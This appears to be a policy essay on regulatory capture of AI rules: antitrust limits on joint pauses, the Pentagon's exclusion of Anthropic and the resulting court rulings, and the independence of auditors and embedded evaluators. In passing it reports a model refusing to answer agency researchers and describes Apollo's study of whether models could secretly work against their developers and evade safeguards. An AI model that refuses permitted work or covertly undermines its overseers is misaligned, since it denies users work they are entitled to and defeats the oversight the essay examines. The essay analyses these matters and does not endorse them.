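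The same person can worry sincerely about AI risks and also benefit from safety rules. Amodei worked on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he probably did not invent his concerns to protect its products. But Hot Air reports that Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, which gives its leaders a strong reason to prefer rules that suit the company. They may not be able to say how much each motive affects their judgement.

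A company's voluntary sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its leaders' statements. Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own, and by the end of November Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models. The delay counts in Anthropic's favour because it might let competitors catch up. A longer delay would be stronger evidence, partly because Anthropic is using this one to protect its model from theft, which also serves its own interests.

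The companies' lobbying is hard to explain as simply an attempt to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for many of its requirements to be removed. If they had mainly wanted to burden small rivals, they would have had reason to campaign for a strict law with a lower threshold, but none of them did. OpenAI could also have called for national rules for a different selfish reason, to escape state laws. In March 2025, it had asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation. But according to Malone News, its September essay endorsed four pending California bills, so escaping state law was probably not its only aim.

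Erickson and Sacks prefer product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them. Erickson says liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic money, whereas audits would not trouble it. He is right that liability is less of a barrier to entry. But Anthropic proposed in 2024 that developers share liability if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. Liability also works badly for very large harms, because a start-up worth $50 million can't pay for $10 billion of damage and so has too little reason to prevent it.

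A rule may be worth having even if it makes an incumbent richer. Suppose a licensing law costs customers $2 billion a year in higher prices, all of which goes to the largest developers. Suppose it also reduces the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The reduction in risk is worth $5 billion a year (0.005 × $1 trillion), so the public gains a net $3 billion a year. If a simpler rule would give the same protection for $500 million a year, the public would gain $4.5 billion. A company that deliberately steered legislators away from the simpler rule would be engaging in weak capture, at a cost to the public of $1.5 billion a year.

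People who think the risk of an AI disaster is close to zero will see higher prices as the only effect of safety rules. Much of the argument about regulatory capture is therefore a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

### Why an agreement to slow down could be illegal

The word "cartel" in Sacks's post has a legal basis. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. American courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harm, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification. These are mainly agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

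A court might not accept safety as a defence. A society of professional engineers once forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them.

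The design of the pause affects the antitrust risk. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, the risk is high. The risk is lower if each company separately hires the same auditor, who then tells them when to stop. The promises, notifications and penalties that would make a pause credible would also help to prove in court that an agreement existed.

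Some antitrust lawyers think AI companies could agree to slow down without breaking the law. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies chose their words badly and could have described a joint effort to write safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions further than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a safety standard could similarly be tempted to do no more than it required.

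About a week after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down for safety but say the plan "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because companies that slow down independently do not break the Sherman Act. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. A court could read this as a promise to act alone or as acceptance of Amodei's offer.

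Erickson's main evidence for capture is Amodei's remark that "for antitrust reasons, it's helpful for the U.S. government to mediate" between the companies. But a company that wanted to obey the law would also say this. Felstead thinks that under current law, Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against an agreement to pause.

The legally safest approach would be a statute that requires every frontier developer to stop when its model reaches a stated danger level, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks such a statute is unlikely soon.

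Official guidance would be quicker but protect companies less. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors at the end of the Biden administration and asked for comments on possible replacements in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). New guidelines could specify when a safety pause would get a full hearing. But they would not stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing, and a customer who wins can collect three times their losses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that an existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

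Congress could also grant an exemption. To keep it from protecting an ordinary cartel, Congress could limit it to named dangers, require a government official to attend the companies' discussions, forbid any talk of prices or customers, and set an end date. The exemption should also leave each company free to be more careful than the others. AI companies seem to have asked for more than this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

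Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors much more than it restricts joint lobbying for laws that hurt their rivals. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railways had not broken the Sherman Act when they campaigned together for laws that would restrict truckers. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore lobby together for a licensing law that would keep out new developers, but they could face a lawsuit if they agreed to delay their next models.

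### How to tell a protective rule from a safety rule

A safety rule should apply to any model with the dangerous capability it targets, including models the rule's supporters already sell. If it exempts existing models and delays new ones, it protects the companies already in the market.

A rule's effect on competition also depends on what newcomers have to prove. Under a safety rule, a developer that passes a published test by a fixed deadline may release its model. The Civil Aeronautics Board instead asked whether the public needed another airline, so established carriers could argue that it did not. Established AI companies could abuse a licensing law in the same way if it let officials consider whether the country already had enough developers.

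Legislators can learn more about a company's motives by offering it a version of the rule that is just as safe but easier on competitors. For example, they could have the government pay for small developers' tests, or approve a model automatically if officials miss the deadline and have found no danger. Automatic approval might weaken safety if the agency were short of staff, so a company could have an honest reason to oppose it. An honest reason to oppose free tests for small developers would be much harder to find, so lobbying against them would be some of the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

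Anthropic's public support for thresholds counts in its favour. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, notes that Amodei repeatedly says regulation should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier. But his November principles are an outline, and the details that would help or hurt new frontier developers have not been written yet.

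## Can a government capture AI regulation for its own ends?

The federal law that Amodei outlined in November would let the government block a model's training, internal use or release. According to the classical theory of capture, companies will turn such a power to their own benefit. Officials can also use authority that a legislature granted for safety to reward allies, punish critics or gain control of AI systems. In that case, the special interest is a president, a party or an agency. Carpenter and Moss's test still requires that policy shift away from the public interest and that the officials intended that shift.

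### How officials can use rules for themselves

In Stigler's theory, industries seek regulation and politicians supply it. In 1987 the economist Fred McChesney pointed out that politicians can also profit from rules they never pass. If a bill would cost a company $100 million, the company should be willing to spend up to $100 million on donations and favours to stop it, so a politician has a reason to threaten to pass it. McChesney called this rent extraction.

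Research on ordinary business permits fits his argument. In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Simeon Djankov and colleagues counted the official steps needed to start a company in 85 countries. Countries that required more steps had more corruption but not better goods. This is only a correlation, and corrupt governments may simply write more rules.

AI law could give officials similar opportunities. If a statute forbids "unacceptable risks to national security" without defining them, an official can decide what the phrase covers after seeing whom it would hurt. Officials with discretion over licences can delay an application from a company they dislike without ever refusing it. Officials can also favour obedient suppliers when they buy AI, or label a company a security threat, which is hard to challenge because courts tend to defer to the government on security.

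A regulator can use its power over one industry to punish a critic in another. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, of pressing insurers to drop the group because of its views on guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. The same department houses the new office that oversees frontier AI developers under New York's RAISE Act.

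### The Department of War and Anthropic

The main AI case began as a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

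In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended this demand to the whole industry, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It offered to help the department move to another supplier.

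Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

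Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes.

The government's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, and later explained that its leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to their limits. He also complained that the company had behaved in an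 "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memo 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract.

During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could access or control a deployed model. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter Claude, shut it down or see the department's prompts once the model was running on government systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might secretly build its own moral judgements into a model before delivering it.

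### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts. The 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act sends challenges directly to the appeals court in Washington, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, while the challenge under the older statute went to a district court in California. The two courts considered much the same events and disagreed:

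| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must there be a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
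| Procedures the department skipped | The errors mattered | The errors were harmless |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won, 2–1 |

The appeals court held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude simply by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On this reading, the government could also designate a software company for being able to cut off customers who don't pay. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that officials could use the law against any contractor that enforced terms they disliked. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

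The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. The district court had given the incident little weight, because that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

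The courts disagreed most about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. But the district court noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for years without alarming anyone, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

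The timing doesn't show whether officials were punishing criticism or the refusal of a contract, because Amodei's public statement was also his final refusal. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the government's case, since he demanded new terms rather than silence. The scale of the punishment and the memo's complaint about the press support Anthropic's. If the department had merely disliked the contract, it could have ended it without stopping its other suppliers from buying Claude for unrelated work. The evidence that officials wanted to punish a critic is therefore strong, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the question unsettled.

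On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

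For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The California court's permanent injunction still blocks the older designation and related actions by other agencies, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

### Should a company set terms for a country's defence?

The department went too far, but its concern was serious. A company that can veto military decisions has power nobody elected it to hold, and voters can't remove the head of Anthropic as they can a president. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, accepts that a supplier may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the district court paid too little attention to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses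 (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who joined a legal brief supporting Anthropic, partly agrees. He writes that he too would probably have refused the deal as defence secretary. He imagines Elon Musk offering the military his Starlink satellites while reserving the right to cancel if he decided a war lacked Congress's approval. No military could safely depend on a service with that condition, however reasonable it sounds. Patel objects only to the government's later attempt to damage Anthropic's business with everyone else.

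This is the right place to draw the line, because the department could have protected its independence by buying from another company, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. The concern would be stronger if only one company could supply what the military needed, or if a supplier could switch off a model in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could not do that with Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its contract's limits on surveillance and weapons. The Pentagon's worry about how a company trains its models is harder to dismiss, because testing may not reveal every task that a model will refuse.

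A contract is also a poor way to protect the public from surveillance. It binds only one supplier, and the company's next chief executive could drop the limits. Congress could decide which kinds of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons are legal, so that "all lawful uses" would exclude the worst of them.

### When the regulator takes a share

Since 2025 the US government has also acquired financial interests in chip companies that it regulates. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. In December Trump set the government's share at 25 percent for Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way abroad.

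Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology from rivals, but under these arrangements the government gives up money whenever it refuses a licence. If the nearly 880,000 chips it had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 sold for an average of $25,000, a 25 percent share would be worth $5.5 billion. An official who thought the sales were too dangerous would have to argue for giving up that revenue as well as argue against Nvidia.

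The arrangements are also legally doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a 2018 law forbids the government from charging a fee for considering an export licence. But the companies best placed to sue wanted the licences, so they had little reason to do so. A defender could reply that a charge makes exports less attractive than a free licence would, and that taxpayers deserve something from a trade the government would have allowed anyway. This defence works only if the money doesn't affect which trades the government allows.

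The government's stake in Intel creates a different conflict. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government about 10 percent of the company for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants Intel had already been awarded or promised, so taxpayers got shares for money they might otherwise have given away. The government took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters.

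The US government bought about 433 million Intel shares, so each $1 rise in Intel's share price is worth about $433 million to it. It also sets tariffs on chips from Intel's foreign competitors and decides what Intel's American competitors may export. In September 2025 Nvidia, which needed export licences from the government, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration played no part in the deal. He may well be right, since the two companies also announced plans to develop chips together, but outsiders can't easily check whether Nvidia hoped to please a regulator.

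Neither arrangement proves that officials have bent a rule to make money. An owner's bias is hard to detect because the government can nearly always give another reason for helping the company. A government stake in a frontier developer would be more worrying, because officials would decide whether that company's models were safe to release.

### Patel's argument against safety law

Patel thinks the Anthropic dispute is a warning about AI regulation in general, because safety law could give further powers of this kind to a government that abuses them. If a statute let officials block any model that posed an "unacceptable risk to national security", a president who wanted to monitor opponents could claim that a model that refused to help was such a risk. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of "manipulate" makes that easier to imagine.

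Patel expects AI to make such abuse far more dangerous. Americans have no Fourth Amendment protection for data they share with banks or phone companies, and the main obstacle to mass surveillance has been a shortage of people to examine the data. He estimates that AI could already process footage from all 100 million security cameras in America for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year.

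One reply is that governments can coerce companies without any AI law. The department used statutes from 2010 and 2018, neither written for frontier AI. Patel himself notes that the federal government controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and buys from the companies that supply Anthropic's chips and funding. Anthropic would have been just as exposed to government pressure if Congress had rejected every AI safety bill.

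But giving the government a new power can still make things worse. The designation affected only part of Anthropic's business, and the company's reported valuation passed $900 billion after its exclusion. If the government had been able to refuse a licence, it could have stopped Anthropic from releasing new models to anyone. Patel's argument is therefore much stronger against licensing than against a disclosure law like California's SB 53.

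Supporters of regulation can also reply that a precise statute leaves officials less discretion. The Anthropic case is good evidence for this, because the narrow term "adversary" protected the company and the broad term "any person" did not. A licensing law could list the dangerous capabilities it covers, name the tests, set a deadline and forbid officials from considering a company's politics or its refusal of a government contract. But a list of tests may be out of date within a year, and if legislators let an agency update it, officials regain some discretion.

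The last reply is that elected officials have a mandate to decide how a country uses AI, while companies have none. This is a good reason to let a legislature overrule a company on safety. It does not show that an official may use a security law to punish criticism, because elected representatives also set the limits in that law. Patel rightly rejects the idea that winning an election entitles a government to a company's help with surveillance, but this objection to compelled service does not count against a democratic decision to require safety tests.

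How much risk of abuse is acceptable depends partly on how dangerous AI is. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila interviews the AI researcher David Krueger, who wants enforceable international limits on AI. Mattila worries that such limits would give governments "extraordinary authority" and help politically connected companies. Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not on the current path, so he has good reason to accept the risk of abuse.

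The licensing law in the earlier example gave the public a net benefit of $3 billion a year. If officials had a 5 percent chance each year of abusing it, the law would still be worthwhile unless the average abuse did more than $60 billion in harm. Bullying one company might do less harm than that, while helping a president stay in power illegally would do far more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely either is.

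### Which kind of capture is easier to reverse?

While courts and elections work, capture by officials is usually easier to reverse than capture by companies. It tends to produce a decision that can be traced to a particular official and a victim who can sue. A judge suspended the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump and Hegseth announced them, and a later defense secretary could withdraw the remaining designation. Companies outlast administrations and can keep defending a favourable rule to each new one. When lobbying removes a duty from a bill, no court can restore it, because legislators are free to leave it out.

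Anthropic could also afford to fight on two fronts for months. A small company might have accepted the department's terms without anyone outside knowing. When officials get their way through pressure that the public doesn't see, the results may last as long as anything lobbyists achieve.

The worst cases of capture by officials are harder to reverse than anything companies are likely to achieve alone. Officials command the police and can choose whom to investigate. If they also gained AI systems that could replace reluctant soldiers and civil servants, they could ignore the courts and elections that normally correct them. This is a reason to limit officials' discretion early, even if most abuses would be temporary.

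Three legal features affect the two kinds of capture differently:

| Feature | Capture by officials | Capture by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Defined terms | Limit whom officials can target | Can limit loopholes, or create them if companies influence the definitions |
| Judicial review | Works well if judges examine the evidence, poorly if they defer | Can correct an agency that ignores a statute, but not a weak statute |
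| Published reasons | Can expose a pretext | Can show who asked for a change |

Defined terms and judicial review are most useful against officials. Definitions are less dependable against companies because a precise definition can still be narrow. The final text of SB 53, for example, makes a theft of model weights reportable only if it leads to death or injury. Courts can sometimes order an agency to do what a statute requires, but people who sue must usually show that the agency's failure harmed them, which is difficult when the harm is a slightly higher risk for everyone.

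A law that required officials to publish specific reasons and disclose who had lobbied them would make both kinds of capture easier to prove. Michael's memo gave the district court some of its best evidence of retaliation, but Anthropic did not see the documents behind the designation until after it had sued. In California, Wiener's office could not tell reporters who had asked for each of the September changes to SB 53.

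## Can outside auditors be independent of the companies they check?

Published reasons are useful only if someone can check the facts behind them, and governments employ few people who can test a frontier model. Legislators and companies have therefore begun to rely on third-party auditors to examine developers' safety claims or practices. But auditors can also be captured. A company that might have tried to influence a regulator can influence its auditor instead, perhaps just by deciding which auditor to hire next year.

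### Who hires the auditor

| Scheme | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who sees the findings | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The client, from auditors the state has approved or registered | The client | SB 813 sets no terms | The client | The client; the state can also strike an auditor off |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | All reasonably necessary material | The state and the public, with redactions | The developer, by hiring someone else the next year |
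| White House accord | The company | Left to the company | Left to the company | A committee of the board | The company |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | The public, with narrow redactions | Anthropic |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; terms for the others are unclear | Selected models, data and staff | The public, in part | OpenAI |

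SB 813, one of the two laws California enacted on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a company may pay the auditor that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the industry will have a say in who qualifies. Each approved auditor must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at particular companies.

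No company has to hire one of these auditors, but a company may want to because if someone sues it over harm from its AI, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept a job with a client while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. That waiting period does not appear in the digest of the final law, although the prospect of a later job could influence an auditor as much as a current offer.

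The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register for a different reason. According to Citizen Portal, its witness argued that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, so a register could promote "questionable audit quality". The chamber represents companies that would rather not face audits, but it has a point, since registration shows customers only that an auditor exists and has paid a fee, not that the auditor is skilled.

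Illinois is the only state that requires audits. From January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the state's law and whether its internal controls work (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor can't have any financial interest in the developer apart from its fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The developer must also hand over unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

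The state will see less than the auditor. The developer sends officials a summary and a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. Developers must keep unredacted reports while they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, so a court might obtain one later. But an official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failure may have no quick way to find out.

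The White House accord promises even less. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits companies to outside assessments of whether their controls are "operating as intended". Each company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak safeguard works as intended. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does not address her question.

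### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman each pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. An evaluator who follows a model's development can investigate decisions that can't be seen in the finished product. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get little access, information or time, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

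Anthropic gave the most access to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents. In October, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

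These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That fear is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and, in a separate incident, had probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive (METR's *Updates*). But the details most useful to a competitor may also be the ones that reveal a danger.

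Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will test models. The two companies also run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

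In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

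Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). An employee who wants to report a hidden problem to the evaluators would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI responds that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

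In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, TheZvi considers the four evaluators well chosen and their projects useful, but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased internal models, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the terms a retreat. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely with outside evaluators, and the published terms support much of their complaint.

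Time can limit an evaluator as much as secrecy does. The outside team that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). It had so much material to read that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it admitted was worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

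According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't ask them to leave. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep an evaluator.

### Why a false approval can pay

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client's model fails a required test. If it approves the model anyway, it can expect another $10 million in fees from the client over the coming years. If it reports the failure, the client will hire someone else. There is a 20 percent chance that a false approval will come to light and cost the auditor a $20 million penalty. A false approval pays if

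(increase in the chance of keeping the client × future fees) > (chance of exposure × penalty)

The left side is $10 million and the right side is $4 million (0.2 × $20 million), so the auditor gains $6 million on average by approving a model that failed. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't change this, because next year's contract still depends on whether the client was happy with this year's audit.

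If a public body assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, an unhappy client could no longer switch auditors. An auditor would then gain nothing from a false approval, which would cost it $4 million on average. If clients still chose their auditors, the government would need to raise the penalty above $50 million, or the chance of exposure above 50 percent, to make a false approval unprofitable. A small auditor might go bankrupt before it paid a penalty that large.

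Concern for its reputation can keep an auditor honest even when clients choose their own auditors. If the auditor has four other clients worth $10 million each, and all of them would leave after a scandal, exposure would cost it $60 million. The expected loss is then $12 million, which makes honesty more profitable. But this works only if the clients need an auditor that outsiders trust, for example because investors or insurers read the reports. A client that only needs a certificate may prefer an auditor known to be lenient.

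### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that these incentives matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required a yearly environmental audit from plants with a high potential to pollute, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's pollution regulator.

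They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put 233 of them under a new system. The other plants went on as before. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated some of the readings, a procedure known as a back-check.
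- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

The researchers also took back-check readings at plants under the old system to check those auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but 59 percent actually did. Suspiciously many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

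Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms.

The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on an index of several pollutants. The drop was modest, but the plants had received no new equipment and faced no stricter limits. Most of the drop came from the plants with the highest readings, which the regulator was most likely to punish. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its own system.

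The trial can't show how much each change contributed, so back-checks and higher fees might have helped a good deal even without random assignment. Auditing a frontier developer is also harder than measuring smoke, because people don't agree on what counts as safe enough.

Some of the method would carry over well. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model and see whether it gets the same score, which is easier than catching a factory on a typical day. Back-checking a judgement that a company's safeguards are adequate would be much harder. Gujarat also has hundreds of factories, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and few auditors could examine them. If there were six developers and three qualified auditors, each auditor would soon be assigned the same client again. Random assignment would still remove most of the client's leverage, because the client couldn't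 decide when that happened, but auditors and developers could form friendships and staff could move between them.

### Bond ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, once sold their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings from before and after the 1974 change in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, it tended to rate the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. The difference disappeared once both charged issuers, because Standard & Poor's had raised its ratings.

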